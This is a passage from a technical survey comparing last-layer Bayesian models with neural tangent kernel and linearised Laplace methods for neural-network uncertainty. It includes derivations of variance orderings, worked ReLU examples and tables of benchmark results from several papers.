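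The modified network outputs f(x) + δ(x), and gradient descent never changes δ. In the wide limit δ is a Gaussian process with covariance H, independent of f₀, so the modified network starts with covariance K + H = Θ. Since δ contains nothing to train, the gradients are the same as before and so are the training dynamics. The coefficients Θ⁻¹Θₓ are now the best ones for the function they predict, and the ensemble's variance becomes

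Θ(x, x) − ΘₓᵀΘ⁻¹Θₓ,

which is the posterior variance under Θ. The independence of δ also settles how this compares with the ordinary ensemble. The new variance is the old one plus the error of guessing δ(x) from its training values, and that error can't be negative. So the last-layer variance is the smallest of the three, the ordinary ensemble's lies in between, and the variance under Θ is the largest.

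The method from the previous section, which perturbs the labels and penalises the distance from the starting weights, still applies when the labels are noisy. He and colleagues prove the same ordering in that case. Computing δ(x) adds little work, since automatic differentiation can do it alongside an ordinary pass through the network.

A test of the theory used 20 noisy points from the curve x sin x, in two clusters, and networks with two hidden layers of 512 units each. Only the modified ensemble reproduced the variances of the exact Gaussian process with kernel Θ. The ordinary ensemble and the last-layer Gaussian process were more confident than the exact process, and were overconfident away from the data.

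The results on real data were mixed. On a set of flight delays in date order, the modified ensembles trained on the first 700,000 flights did slightly worse than ordinary ensembles when the test flights resembled the training data, and better as the flights became less similar to it. With the modification, networks trained on handwritten digits made about 0.2% more errors on digits, but on a mixture of digits and unfamiliar letters their error at a confidence threshold of 0.6 was over 15% lower. The modification made no clear difference for networks trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on a mixture with photographs of house numbers. He and colleagues also had to tune the scale of the class labels relative to Θ, and found that this setting could trade performance on familiar data against performance on unfamiliar data. They concede that nobody can say in general when the larger variance will help,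 because every model is misspecified in practice.

### Getting the posterior from ordinary training

Calvo-Ordoñez, Palla and Ciosek (2024), in *Epistemic Uncertainty and Observation Noise with the Neural Tangent Kernel*, obtain the posterior mean under Θ without sampling, by training a single wide network. They add the network's starting outputs f₀ to the labels, train with a penalty β‖·‖² on how far all the weights move from their starting values, and subtract f₀(x) from the trained network's output. If the loss averages the squared errors over the N training points, the penalty corresponds to λ = Nβ, and the result is ΘₓᵀM⁻¹y, where M = Θ + λI.

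The variance requires a little more algebra. Take s² = 1. The reduction in variance due to the data is ΘₓᵀM⁻¹Θₓ, and writing M⁻¹ as M⁻¹(Θ + λI)M⁻¹ splits it into

Σᵢ κᵢ(ΘₓᵀM⁻¹eᵢ)² + λ‖M⁻¹Θₓ‖²,

where the eᵢ are the eigenvectors of Θ and the κᵢ their eigenvalues. The quantity ΘₓᵀM⁻¹eᵢ is what a network predicts at x if we train it with the eigenvector eᵢ in place of the labels. So a few extra training runs, one for each of the leading eigenvectors, give most of the reduction. Leaving out the rest makes the variance too large, never too small. On a one-dimensional toy problem, five extra networks gave a picture close to the exact posterior. These runs never use the real labels, which don't affect the variance.

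A classifier trained with the usual cross-entropy loss can fit a label perfectly only by sending its outputs to infinity, which takes the weights far from where the linearisation holds. Plenk, Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues (2026), in *The Neural Tangent Kernel for Classification*, prove that penalising the distance from the starting weights prevents this in wide networks. With this penalty, each trained network is, up to a rescaling, the most probable function under a Gaussian process with kernel Θ whose prior mean is that network's random starting function. These starting functions have covariance K rather than Θ, so the spread of the ensemble still isn't a Bayesian posterior.

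### Why the full variance is never smaller

The variance ordering above is for infinitely wide networks. A similar inequality between the full linearised model and the last-layer model holds at any width, for any fixed φ and ψ, and has a short proof.

Both models are Bayesian linear regressions. The full one uses all the gradients as features, so it splits the unknown function into two independent parts,

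f(x) = g(x) + h(x), with g(x) = φ(x)ᵀw and h(x) = ψ(x)ᵀc,

and gives every entry of w and c a prior variance of s². (The fixed terms of the Taylor expansion don't affect the variance.) The labels are y = g + h + ε, with noise variance σ².

Now suppose someone revealed h completely. We could subtract it from the labels and would be left with g + ε, which is exactly the last-layer model with the same φ, σ² and s². Since h(x) would be known, the remaining uncertainty about f(x) would be the last-layer variance v(x), whatever values h and the labels took. By the law of total variance,

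Var[f(x) | y] = v(x) + Var[E(f(x) | y, h) | y].

The second term is the uncertainty that learning h would remove. It is never negative, so the full linearised model's variance is at least as large as the last-layer model's.

The gap can be large. With 50 features, the last-layer variances at 1,000 training points average less than 5% of the noise variance, because their sum is bounded by σ²r. The gradients with respect to the weights between two hidden layers of 50 units alone add 2,500 features. That is more than the number of training points, so a bound of this kind no longer restricts the variances.

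The proof assumes that the two models have the same σ² and the same s². If these constants are fitted separately for each model, the order may be reversed.

### One training point

A network with one hidden layer of infinitely many ReLUs makes the sizes concrete. It has no biases, the inputs have length 1, and hidden unit j receives √2 cⱼ·x, where the entries of cⱼ are standard normal. If θ is the angle between x and x′, the last-layer kernel is the one from the previous section,

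K = (1/π)[sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ].

For the earlier layer, the gradient with respect to cⱼ is √2 wⱼx/√r when unit j is active and zero otherwise. The inner product of two such gradients is therefore an average of 2wⱼ² x·x′ over the units, counting only those active on both inputs. A unit is active on both with probability (π − θ)/2π, and wⱼ² averages 1, so

H = (1/π)(π − θ) cos θ.

At θ = 0 both kernels equal 1, which makes K(x, x) = 1 and Θ(x, x) = 2.

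For one noiseless training point x₁ and a test input x 60° away, K is 0.609 and H is 0.333, so Θ is 0.942. The last-layer variance at x is 1 − 0.609² = 0.629. Under Θ the variance is 2 − 0.942²/2 = 1.556. In an ordinary ensemble, training changes the output at x by 0.942/2 = 0.471 times the change at x₁, so the variance is 1 − 2 × 0.471 × 0.609 + 0.471² = 0.648. The table gives the results of the same calculations at other angles.

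| Angle from the training point | Last layer (K) | Ordinary ensemble | All layers (Θ) | Θ variance ÷ K variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10° | 0.029 | 0.030 | 0.165 | 5.70 |
| 60° | 0.629 | 0.648 | 1.556 | 2.47 |
| 90° | 0.899 | 0.924 | 1.949 | 2.17 |
| 180° | 1.000 | 1.000 | 2.000 | 2.00 |

The ordinary ensemble has only about 3% more variance than the last-layer model at 60° and 90°, even though its members trained every layer. Most of the gap up to Θ is a difference in scale, because Θ starts with twice the prior variance. Multiplying the last-layer variances by 2.3 brings them within about 7% of the Θ variances at both angles.

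However, no single scaling factor makes the two variances equal at every angle. At 10° the rescaled last-layer variance would be 0.067, compared with 0.165 under Θ. Close to the training point, the variance under K shrinks with the square of the angle, while under Θ it shrinks only in proportion to the angle. Functions drawn from the Θ process are rougher, so a data point gives less information about nearby values. This matters less for predicting new noisy labels, since near the data the noise variance may be larger than both.

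### Linearising at the trained weights

So far the kernel has come from gradients at the random initial weights. For a trained network, the usual choice is to take the gradients at the trained weights, and the standard method is the linearised Laplace approximation.

The ordinary Laplace approximation replaces the posterior over the weights with a Gaussian centred on the trained weights. Its covariance is the inverse of the matrix of second derivatives of the negative log posterior. That matrix is hard to handle for a neural network, so practitioners drop the terms that come from the network's own curvature. Let J be the N by (r + m) matrix of gradients at the trained weights, with Φ and Ψ side by side. For regression the covariance becomes

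(JᵀJ/σ² + I/s²)⁻¹ = σ²(JᵀJ + λI)⁻¹.

Dropping the curvature amounts to replacing the network with its linearisation, so the linearised version of the method also predicts with the linearised network. The variance at x is then the last-layer formula with the full gradient in place of φ(x), and the algebra that turned the last-layer model into a Gaussian process works again:

s²[Θ(x, x) − Θₓᵀ(Θ + λI)⁻¹Θₓ],

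with Θ taken at the trained weights. Deng, Zhou and Zhu (2022), in *Accelerated Linearized Laplace Approximation for Bayesian Deep Learning*, give the derivation in a form that also covers classification. The mean prediction is that of the trained network itself. When the labels have no noise, the picture is geometric. According to *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (2026), the posterior covariance is the prior covariance projected onto the directions in weight space that leave the linearised network's training outputs unchanged.

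The one-feature example from the first section (training inputs 1 and 2, σ² = 0.25, s² = 1) becomes a two-layer network if its feature comes from a hidden weight c, so that f(x) = wcx. If training ended at c = 1 and w = 0.952, the gradient with respect to c is 0.952x, so Θ(x, x′) = (1 + 0.907)xx′. Counting both layers is therefore the same as raising the prior variance of the slope from 1 to 1.907. Yet the variance at x = 3 rises only from 0.429 to 0.439, because the two data points already determine the slope fairly precisely. The earlier layers add a lot of variance only where the data say little and the prior still largely determines the variance.

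Counting every layer requires a very large matrix. With N training points and C outputs, Θ is NC by NC, and the alternative is a matrix with one row per weight. Practitioners use approximations instead, and Gillis and Trappenberg observe that the most practical versions of Laplace keep only the last layer. Much of the evidence on "Laplace" methods therefore comes from last-layer models.

*Uncertainty Quantification with the Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel* (Wilson, van der Heide and colleagues, 2025) avoids the large matrix by sampling. The method linearises the trained network, perturbs its weights with Gaussian noise of variance γ², and refits the linearised network to the training data by gradient descent. The final weights depend on the perturbation only in directions orthogonal to the network's gradients at the training points. Under mild conditions, the refitted networks are samples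 from the posterior under Θ without label noise, with its covariance multiplied by γ², even at finite width. For regression, γ can be set after all the training has finished.

On two small regression datasets, the sampled full linearisation did about as well as linearised Laplace with the full matrix (NLL of −2.40 against −2.48 on energy efficiency, and −0.80 against −0.78 on the robot arm). For image classification, with networks trained on MNIST and another image set as the unfamiliar data, its AUROC was 0.930, against 0.888 for last-layer Laplace. But the plain trained network, with no Bayesian treatment, also scored 0.888. This could be because the last-layer variances were too small to change the class probabilities much, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the choice of layers from that of the choice of scale.

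Deng, Zhou and Zhu found that linearised Laplace can become overconfident as data are added, even when it counts every layer. They fitted their approximation of full linearised Laplace to growing subsets of CIFAR-10, using ResNets (a common image architecture) that were already trained. As they added data, the test NLL first fell and then rose, because the variance kept shrinking while the model's errors did not. The last-layer version showed the same pattern, and tuning the prior variance helped but did not remove the effect.

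### Folding the earlier layers into the last one

The most direct challenge to the plain last-layer model comes from Calvo-Ordoñez, Plenk and colleagues, whose *Richer Bayesian Last Layers with Subsampled NTK Features* appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. They try to include the earlier layers while still inverting only an r by r matrix. Their method, Rich-BLL, assumes that the earlier layers' gradients are approximately a linear function of the last-layer features,

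ψ(x) ≈ Aφ(x),

and estimates the m by r matrix A by least squares on the training inputs. Substituting this into the neural tangent kernel gives

Θ(x, x′) ≈ φ(x)ᵀ(I + AᵀA)φ(x′).

A last-layer model has exactly this kernel if its output weights have prior covariance s²(I + AᵀA) instead of s²I. So Rich-BLL is still a last-layer model, but with a prior that allows more variation along those directions of feature space where the earlier layers' gradients are large. With s² = 1, as in the paper, the posterior variance is

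φ(x)ᵀ[ΦᵀΦ/σ² + (I + AᵀA)⁻¹]⁻¹φ(x).

The theorem about this variance follows because I + AᵀA is at least I in every direction, so its inverse is at most I. This can only make the bracket smaller, and therefore the bracket's inverse larger. The variance is therefore never below that of the plain last-layer model with the same σ².

Like the last layer alone, the method has a prior that covers only r directions, so the σ²r bound still holds, and any part of ψ(x) outside the span of the last-layer features is lost. Calvo-Ordoñez, Plenk and colleagues bound the resulting error in the variance by the size of that lost part on the training and test inputs. Their bound contains a factor 1/σ², so it loosens when the labels have little noise. If the neural tangent kernel matrix on the training inputs has rank r or less, and the last-layer features are linearly independent there, nothing is lost on those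 inputs. In their networks, a few eigenvalues of that matrix account for most of its trace, and they infer that the lost part is small. They acknowledge that this doesn't strictly follow, since the dominant directions could lie outside the span of the last-layer features.

The matrix A can be enormous, because m is nearly the total number of weights, but the method never stores it. It needs only the r by r matrix AᵀA, and multiplying the gradients by a random matrix with far fewer columns approximately preserves the required inner products. A random subset of k training points can also replace the full set. The resulting error shrinks like 1/√k, and its bound doesn't grow with N.

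For regression, the networks had two hidden layers of 50 units. Every method built on the trained network uses that network's predictions as its mean, so the plain last layer and Rich-BLL differ in NLL only because of their variances. The table gives the average test NLL over 20 random seeds. It includes a deep ensemble and the variational Bayesian last layer (VBLL), which also treats only the last layer as uncertain but fits an approximate posterior for it by variational inference.

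| Dataset | Plain last layer | Rich-BLL | VBLL | Deep ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston housing | 2.78 | 2.61 | 2.75 | 2.48 |
| Concrete strength | 3.39 | 3.10 | 3.19 | 3.15 |
| Energy efficiency | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.94 |
| Power plant | 2.82 | 2.78 | 2.78 | 2.75 |
| Wine quality | 1.03 | 1.00 | 1.05 | 0.98 |

Rich-BLL beats the plain last layer on all five datasets, by a wide margin on concrete and a small one on power and wine. The Boston result is less reliable. Rich-BLL's NLL there was 2.62 in the main results, with 40% of the training data, but between 2.79 and 2.83 in a separate experiment that varied the share from 30% to 90%, which is no better than the plain last layer's 2.78.

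The largest difference appeared in a decision problem called the Wheel bandit. At each step, a program sees a point in a disk and picks one of five actions. One action pays a high reward, but only in a small region that shrinks as the problem gets harder. The program uses Thompson sampling: it draws a plausible reward for each action from the model's posterior and takes the action with the highest draw. If the posterior variance is too small, the program may never try the action that occasionally pays a high reward. Regret is the reward lost by not choosing the best action, relative to a policy that picks at random. At the hardest setting, it was 21.8 for Rich-BLL, 24.4 for VBLL and 55.8 for the plain last layer.

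To test detection of unfamiliar inputs, Calvo-Ordoñez, Plenk and colleagues trained models on red wines and used the variance to pick out white ones. AUROC was 0.96 for Rich-BLL, 0.88 for the plain last layer and 0.95 for VBLL. Because AUROC doesn't depend on the variance's overall scale, Rich-BLL's improvement over the plain last layer must come from the shape of the new prior or from a change in its size relative to σ², and so in λ.

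On CIFAR-10 the gains over the plain last layer were smaller. The ECE fell from 0.046 to 0.029, and the AUROC against house numbers rose from 0.88 to 0.91, where the standard errors are 0.01 to 0.02. Dropout, which makes predictions with random units switched off, did better on both, with an ECE of 0.013 and an AUROC of 0.92.

These experiments show that a plain last layer with s² fixed at 1 can be badly overconfident. They are weaker evidence that fixing this requires accounting for the earlier layers. VBLL, which treats only the last layer as Bayesian, matches Rich-BLL on energy and power and nearly matches it on the bandit and the wines. Calvo-Ordoñez, Plenk and colleagues chose the noise variance for regression on validation data but did not tune the plain last layer's prior variance. Wilson and colleagues' 2026 comparison found no meaningful gain from linearising the whole network.

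## The case that the last layer is enough

The claim that a Bayesian last layer is enough is older than the 2026 comparison by Wilson and colleagues. It began with the narrower problem of classifiers that are almost certain about inputs unlike anything in their training data. *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020) proved that a Gaussian distribution over the last layer's weights alone limits that certainty.

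### A ceiling on confidence far from the data

A two-class network turns its output f(x) into a probability with sigmoid(f) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶠ). Its confidence is the probability of the more likely class. A ReLU network divides the input space into finitely many regions and is linear plus a constant within each. If we multiply an input x by a growing factor δ, the point eventually enters a region that it never leaves. From then on the output changes at a constant rate, so for almost every x its magnitude grows without bound and the confidence tends to 1. Hein and two co-authors proved this in 2019.

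With class labels, the exact posterior over the last layer's weights isn't Gaussian, so Kristiadi and colleagues use the Laplace approximation, a Gaussian centred on the trained weights ŵ. Its covariance is P = (D + I/s²)⁻¹, where D is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. The output f at x is then Gaussian with mean μ(x) = φ(x)ᵀŵ and variance v(x) = φ(x)ᵀPφ(x), and the predicted probability is the average of sigmoid(f) over this distribution.

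This average has no exact formula, but the probit approximation comes close. Let G be the cumulative distribution function of a standard normal variable n. The curve G(tf) with t² = π/8 has the same slope at zero as the sigmoid and stays near it elsewhere. G(tf) is the probability that n is below tf, which is the probability that n/t − f is negative. If f is itself Gaussian, then n/t − f is Gaussian with mean −μ and variance 8/π + v, so the average of G(tf) is exactly G(μ/√(8/π + v)). Going back from G to the sigmoid gives

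p(y = 1 | x) ≈ sigmoid(μ(x) / √(1 + πv(x)/8)).

The variance shrinks the output towards zero, which moves the probability towards one half. The output keeps its sign, so the predicted class and the accuracy stay the same. For example, an output of 3 gives a confidence of 0.953 in an ordinary network, and a variance of 4 lowers it to 0.867.

Far from the data, the features grow in proportion to δ, so φ(δx) is δz plus a constant vector, for some fixed vector z. The mean then grows like δ and the variance like δ². The 1 under the square root stops mattering, δ cancels, and the argument of the sigmoid tends in absolute value to

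|zᵀŵ| / √(π zᵀPz/8) ≤ ‖ŵ‖ / √(πκ/8),

where κ is the smallest eigenvalue of P. The inequality holds because |zᵀŵ| is at most ‖z‖‖ŵ‖ and zᵀPz is at least κ‖z‖². The confidence therefore has a ceiling below 1, which depends only on the last layer's weights and their covariance.

In the example, suppose the features grow exactly in proportion to δ. At ten times the distance, the mean is 30 and the variance is 400. The ordinary network's confidence is within one part in a trillion of 1, while the Bayesian network's is 0.916 and never rises above that at any distance. But 0.916 is high for an input that resembles nothing in the training set, and it is higher than the 0.867 at the original distance.

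Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig later addressed this weakness in *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence*. They trace it to the finite number of ReLU features, which makes the variance grow only quadratically with distance δ. A Gaussian process with infinitely many ReLUs spread along the input axes has a variance that grows cubically. Adding that variance to the network's own makes the argument of the sigmoid fall like 1/√δ, so the confidence tends to one half, or to 1/C with C classes. Including uncertainty in the earlier layers' weights would not have the same effect, because the variance of a linearised network with a Gaussian over all its weights also grows only quadratically. The 2020 paper proves a similar ceiling on confidence for that network.

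The ceiling also rises as data accumulate, because P shrinks. With a hundred times as many similar examples, the variance of 4 would fall to about 0.04 if the prior contributes little, and the ceiling would be almost exactly 1. Marković, Heins and colleagues (2026), in *Variational Filtering for Bayesian Last Layers with an Independent Binary Probit Surrogate*, object that confidence then depends on how much data the layer has processed overall, regardless of the evidence about the particular input. They add a little variance to every weight before each batch of data, which keeps the posterior variance above a floor. They tested how well classifiers trained on CIFAR, using frozen features from a large pretrained image model, could reject unfamiliar images. At a true-positive rate of 95%, their method's false-positive rate was 1.4 to 3.2 times lower than that of the better of two other last-layer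 methods.

### The evidence from 2020

In their two-class experiments, Kristiadi and colleagues used the two classes that were hardest to tell apart in each of four image datasets. The ordinary networks had a mean confidence of 99% or more on unfamiliar inputs, which were images of random noise multiplied by 100. The last-layer Laplace approximation lowered this to 67.5% for MNIST and to between 50% and 54% for the other three. The AUROC between test images and noise was 0.94 or higher on all four. But the researchers chose the prior variance partly to make confidence low on noise images, so the test favoured their method.

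The same variance also reduced confidence on ordinary test images, from 99.9% to 79.4% on the MNIST pair and from 96.3% to 76.4% on the CIFAR-10 pair. The predicted classes stayed the same, so accuracy did too, and it can't match both confidence figures. At least one of the two versions was therefore badly miscalibrated on familiar data.

In the experiments that used all the classes of each dataset, they also tried Laplace approximations over every layer, simplifying the covariance to make it manageable. The last-layer version had a higher AUROC than the Kronecker-factored method, the better-structured of these, on five of eight pairs of real datasets, and the two never differed by more than 2.4 percentage points. Predicting the CIFAR-10 test set took 1.7 seconds with the last-layer version and 151 seconds with the Kronecker-factored method.

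Far-away noise on MNIST was an exception. The last-layer network had a mean confidence of 99.9% on it and an AUROC of 0.096, so it was usually more confident about noise than about digits. The Kronecker-factored method had a mean confidence of 55.6% and an AUROC of 0.973. The theorem guarantees a bound on confidence below 1, but that bound can be too close to 1 to matter in practice.

The all-layer methods in these experiments sampled all the network's weights from a simplified Gaussian, so the experiments don't test how a last-layer model compares with a full linearised model.

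### Comparing the two kernels by free energy

Wilson and colleagues treat that comparison as a choice between two Gaussian-process priors, one with the last-layer kernel and one with the neural tangent kernel. They score each prior by its free energy, where lower is better.

Their theory concerns networks with random weights. The number of training points N, the input dimension and the width of every hidden layer grow to infinity in fixed proportions. The usual infinite-width limit holds N fixed while the width grows, so it can't describe the case where N is much larger than the width. With proportional growth, the ratio of N to the width stays fixed and can be large or small.

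The labels are independent standard normal numbers, unrelated to the inputs, so the free energy depends on the kernel matrix only through its eigenvalues. Fan and Wang had worked out the limiting distribution of these eigenvalues in 2020. By the theorem, the free energy per training point converges to a limit that is the solution of a system of equations. In simulations with 1,000 inputs and widths from 200 to 10,000, the actual free energy agreed closely with this limit.

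At the two extremes the solution simplifies to

½(1/V + ln V + ln 2π),

where V depends on the kernel. This is the average penalty for a model that treats every label as independent noise with variance V, when the true variance is 1. It is lowest at V = 1, where it equals 1.419. For Gaussian inputs, the limiting formulas amount to the following values of V.

| Model | Widths far above N | N far above the widths |
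|---|---|---|
| Last layer | σ² + s² | σ² |
| All layers | σ² + As² | σ² + Bs² |

The constants A and B depend on the activation function and the depth. With one hidden layer, A is 1 plus the activation function's mean squared slope at a standard normal input, and B is the variance of that slope.

When the widths are far above N, the inputs are nearly perpendicular to one another, and both kernel matrices become multiples of the identity. Both models can then reach the minimum if σ² is below 1. They differ only in the prior variance they need, which is s² = 1 − σ² for the last layer and s² = (1 − σ²)/A for the full linearised model.

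When N is much larger than the widths, the full linearised model has a clear advantage. The last-layer kernel matrix has rank at most r, so in nearly all of the N directions in which the labels can vary, the last-layer model has only noise variance, V = σ². The full model also uses the gradients with respect to the earlier weights, which are far more numerous and give each training point its own prior variance, Bs², so a suitable s² makes V equal to 1. If σ² = 0.01, the last-layer model has a free energy of 48.6 per label, while the full model can still reach 1.419.

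This regime is common in practice. ImageNet has 1.28 million training images, more than 600 for each of the 2,048 last-layer features in ResNet-50, a standard image network. But the gap comes from holding σ² at a small value. With σ² = 1, the last-layer formula also gives 1.419, and 1 is the correct noise variance because the labels in the theorem are pure noise.

That assumption also limits what the theorem can show about uncertainty. No kernel can predict labels that have nothing to do with the inputs, so the free energy only measures how well each model matches random noise of unit variance. A kernel can't score better by producing plausible functions or by giving higher uncertainty in the right places. Wilson and colleagues acknowledge that their assumptions prevent a direct connection to networks trained on realistic data. Their assumptions also include a twice-differentiable activation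 function, which excludes the ReLU.

They also cite, in favour of the last layer, that its free energy improves with width over a larger range of σ² and s² than the full model's does. This compares each model with a narrower version of itself, and the last layer has more room to improve because its narrow version does so badly.

### Why the advantage disappeared after training

Wilson and colleagues then recomputed both kernels while training the networks. They used Gaussian data, labels from a simple sine function, MNIST, CIFAR-10 and several of the small regression datasets. The last-layer model's free energy started far above the full model's and ended below it. They conclude that the disadvantage was an artefact of random initialisation.

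The algebra suggests another explanation. For the trained networks, they set the prior mean to the network's own prediction, so the free energy is, up to a constant,

½ eᵀ(s²K + σ²I)⁻¹e + ½ log det(s²K + σ²I),

where e is the vector of training errors and K stands for either kernel's matrix. Training drives e to zero and the first term with it. In their measurements the log-determinant hardly moved. The earlier layers' contribution to the neural tangent kernel can only increase the determinant. Once the training errors are gone, the last-layer model therefore always has the lower free energy at the same σ² and s², whatever the data.

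By the same formula, reducing s² towards zero would further improve the score of either model, and the best-scoring model would have no uncertainty about the function. The prior mean came from training on the labels, so this free energy doesn't measure how probable the labels were before the model saw them, and it gives little evidence about which variance is better calibrated. The first term also fell during training when computed with a prior mean of zero. That is better evidence, because it means that training aligned the kernels with the labels.

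One result extends the theory to trained networks in a special case. Wang and colleagues proved in 2023 that when a network with one hidden layer is trained by gradient descent with small enough steps, the eigenvalues of both kernel matrices tend to their values at initialisation. The limits above then hold for a new task whose labels are again random. The result doesn't cover stochastic gradient descent or Adam, the usual training methods.

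### Sampling from a last layer without label noise

To sample from both posteriors in large models, Wilson and colleagues adapt the perturb-and-refit sampler they introduced in 2025 for the full linearised network. The new version can perturb and refit any subset of the weights, so choosing only the output weights gives the last-layer model. The refitting targets are the training labels in regression and the trained network's own outputs in classification.

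As in the original version, refitting removes the random perturbation except along directions of weight space that the training data leave undetermined, because the gradient along those directions is zero. The full network usually has far more weights than training points, so it has many such directions.

A last layer usually has fewer weights than there are training points, and then there may be no undetermined direction at all. The exact noiseless posterior has zero variance everywhere in that case. The sampler still gives a spread in practice, because many directions are only weakly determined. Suppose qᵢ is an eigenvector of ΦᵀΦ with eigenvalue κᵢ. After t steps with a small learning rate η, the perturbation along qᵢ has shrunk by a factor of e^(−ηκᵢt), so the variance at x is

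s² Σᵢ e^(−2ηκᵢt) (φ(x)·qᵢ)².

If ηt = 100, a direction with eigenvalue 1 keeps essentially none of its prior variance, while one with eigenvalue 0.001 keeps 82%. The exact posterior with label noise has the same form, with λ/(κᵢ + λ) in place of the exponential, so stopping early acts roughly like a regularisation constant of size 1/(ηt).

Wilson and colleagues describe this as deleting directions that contribute little to the predictions, and they cite studies that found last-layer features to be close to low-dimensional. However, the sampler's variance then depends on the length of the refit. On the energy-efficiency data, the last layer's 150 features had full numerical rank, which left essentially no direction undetermined. Nearly all of the last-layer variance there must therefore come from stopping the refit after 150 passes through the data.

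### Regression on nine datasets

The regression experiments used nine UCI datasets and small networks with last layers of 50 to 150 units. The table shows the test NLL for both models, with the spread over ten runs (three for the song data). The labels appear to be standardised, so these values aren't comparable with the NLLs in earlier sections.

| Dataset | All layers | Last layer |
|---|---|---|
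| Energy efficiency | −2.40 ± 0.21 | −2.56 ± 0.19 |
| Kin8nm (robot arm) | −0.80 ± 0.03 | −0.83 ± 0.02 |
| Protein structure | 0.21 ± 0.05 | 0.25 ± 0.03 |
| Concrete strength | −0.32 ± 0.50 | −0.56 ± 0.22 |
| Ship propulsion | −2.55 ± 0.13 | −2.66 ± 0.17 |
| Power plant | −0.89 ± 0.02 | −0.90 ± 0.03 |
| Wine quality | 0.28 ± 0.07 | 0.31 ± 0.07 |
| Yacht hydrodynamics | −1.56 ± 2.32 | −2.20 ± 1.21 |
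| Song release year | 0.65 ± 0.06 | 0.40 ± 0.02 |

The last layer has the lower NLL on seven datasets, but most of the differences are smaller than the spread. The clearest exception is the song data, where the last layer does better. These results count against the idea that a last-layer model must be overconfident. They don't contradict the proof that its variance is never larger than the full model's, which assumes that both models use the same σ² and s². Wilson and colleagues gave each model its own scale, fitted on validation data. In a toy problem with 20 points from a cubic curve, they multiplied the last layer's variance by 2,000 and the full model's by 200 to suit the problem. Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues, whose plain last layer did worse, fixed its prior variance at 1.

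The two models have nearly the same calibration errors. The errors range from 0.000 to 0.012, and the largest difference between the models is 0.004, on the yacht data. The scale was chosen to minimise this same error on validation data, and a single constant is often enough to make the average coverage right.

### Image classifiers and a language model

For classification, Wilson and colleagues mostly measured how well the variance of the predicted class's probability ranks inputs. They computed one AUROC for separating wrong predictions from correct ones on the ordinary test set, and another for separating unfamiliar images from correctly classified familiar ones. The networks ranged from LeNet, a small early convolutional network, to ResNet-50 on ImageNet. The unfamiliar images were digits for networks trained on FashionMNIST (small pictures of clothing), CIFAR-100 for those trained on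 CIFAR-10 and vice versa, and photographs of plants for those trained on ImageNet.

| Network and data | Wrong predictions, all layers | Wrong predictions, last layer | Unfamiliar images, all layers | Unfamiliar images, last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 0.987 | 0.985 | 0.961 | 0.928 |
| LeNet, FashionMNIST | 0.879 | 0.881 | 0.946 | 0.887 |
| ResNet-9, MNIST | 0.988 | 0.988 | 0.981 | 0.983 |
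| ResNet-9, FashionMNIST | 0.921 | 0.919 | 0.977 | 0.965 |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 0.906 | 0.922 | 0.896 | 0.896 |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | 0.770 | 0.826 | 0.792 | 0.838 |
| ResNet-50, house numbers | 0.910 | 0.915 | 0.922 | 0.904 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.813 | 0.811 | 0.796 | 0.773 |

Across the eight rows, the two models differ by an average of 1.1% on wrong predictions and 1.2% on unfamiliar images. The average differences are also below 2% for the test log-likelihood, and when mutual information, another measure of disagreement between samples, replaces the variance. These averages are the basis for the paper's conclusion that neither model is consistently better.

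The last layer is as good as the full model or slightly better at spotting wrong predictions, but the full model is better at spotting unfamiliar images on five of the table's eight rows and level on CIFAR-10. CIFAR-100 is the only row where the last layer has a sizeable advantage, and without it the average difference in favour of the full model rises from 1.2% to 2.2%. With mutual information as the score, the full model detects unfamiliar images better on seven rows, including CIFAR-100, and worse only on ImageNet. The table doesn't report the spread over repeated runs, so it is hard to know how many of the smaller differences are real.

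The largest gap is on FashionMNIST with LeNet, where the last layer scored 0.887 and the full model 0.946. The last layer therefore ranked about 11% of random pairs wrongly and the full model about 5%. Too few samples can't explain the gap, since the last layer had 100 and the full model had 10. The sampler might explain it, because a Laplace approximation to the last-layer posterior with a Kronecker-factored covariance reached 0.937 on the same task. On MNIST, however, the Laplace approximation did no better than 0.932, compared with 0.961 for the full model.

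Sampling only the last layer saves a lot of computation for bigger networks. On CIFAR-10, sampling took 34 seconds for the last layer and more than seven and a half minutes for the full ResNet-50, while a deep ensemble of ten networks took about 48 hours. On ImageNet, the last layer took 10.7 hours and 15 gigabytes of memory, and the full network took 22 hours and 66 gigabytes. For LeNet, the last layer was slightly slower, because other work, such as loading the data, takes most of the time.

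The one test on language used GPT-2, a 124-million-parameter model from 2019, fine-tuned to classify film reviews as positive or negative. The AUROC for spotting wrong predictions was 0.823 for the last layer and 0.842 for the full network, with spreads of 0.025 and 0.015 over five runs. The last layer took 0.26 hours and used 21 gigabytes of memory, compared with 2.55 hours and 71 gigabytes for the full network. The experiment tested only how well each method spotted errors on familiar reviews, the kind of task on which the image classifiers also showed little difference.

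Wilson and colleagues infer from the similar performance of the full linearised model and the last-layer model that a network's uncertainty lies in how it uses its features rather than in the features themselves. Their own results for deep ensembles make this doubtful. The members of an ensemble learn different features, and the ensemble was better than both other models at detecting unfamiliar images on five of the seven image tasks where they could run one. On MNIST with ResNet-9, for example, its AUROC was 0.992, compared with 0.981 for the full linearised model and 0.983 for the last layer. Linearising a single trained network, with any number of its layers, captures only small changes to the features that network learned.

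## How wide the network must be

The equivalences in the earlier sections are exact at infinite width. A real network departs from them in three ways, each with its own required width. A narrow network may not train like its linearisation, its kernel depends on its random initial weights, and the number of last-layer units r, relative to the number of training points N, limits how much uncertainty a last-layer model can express. The proven width requirements for a network to train like its linearisation run to 10¹⁵ units and more, while the ratio of N to r already matters in networks with 50 units.

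### Distance from the linearised network

Suppose every hidden layer has r units and gradient descent trains them all. Calvo-Ordoñez, Plenk and colleagues (2026), in *A Gaussian Process View on Observation Noise and Initialization*, prove that with high probability over the starting weights, the outputs of the network and of its linearisation differ by at most

C₂ (log r)ᶜ/√r

at every moment of training and for every input of length at most 1. The exponent c depends only on the architecture. The theorem also covers training with a penalty on the distance from the starting weights, which the next section discusses.

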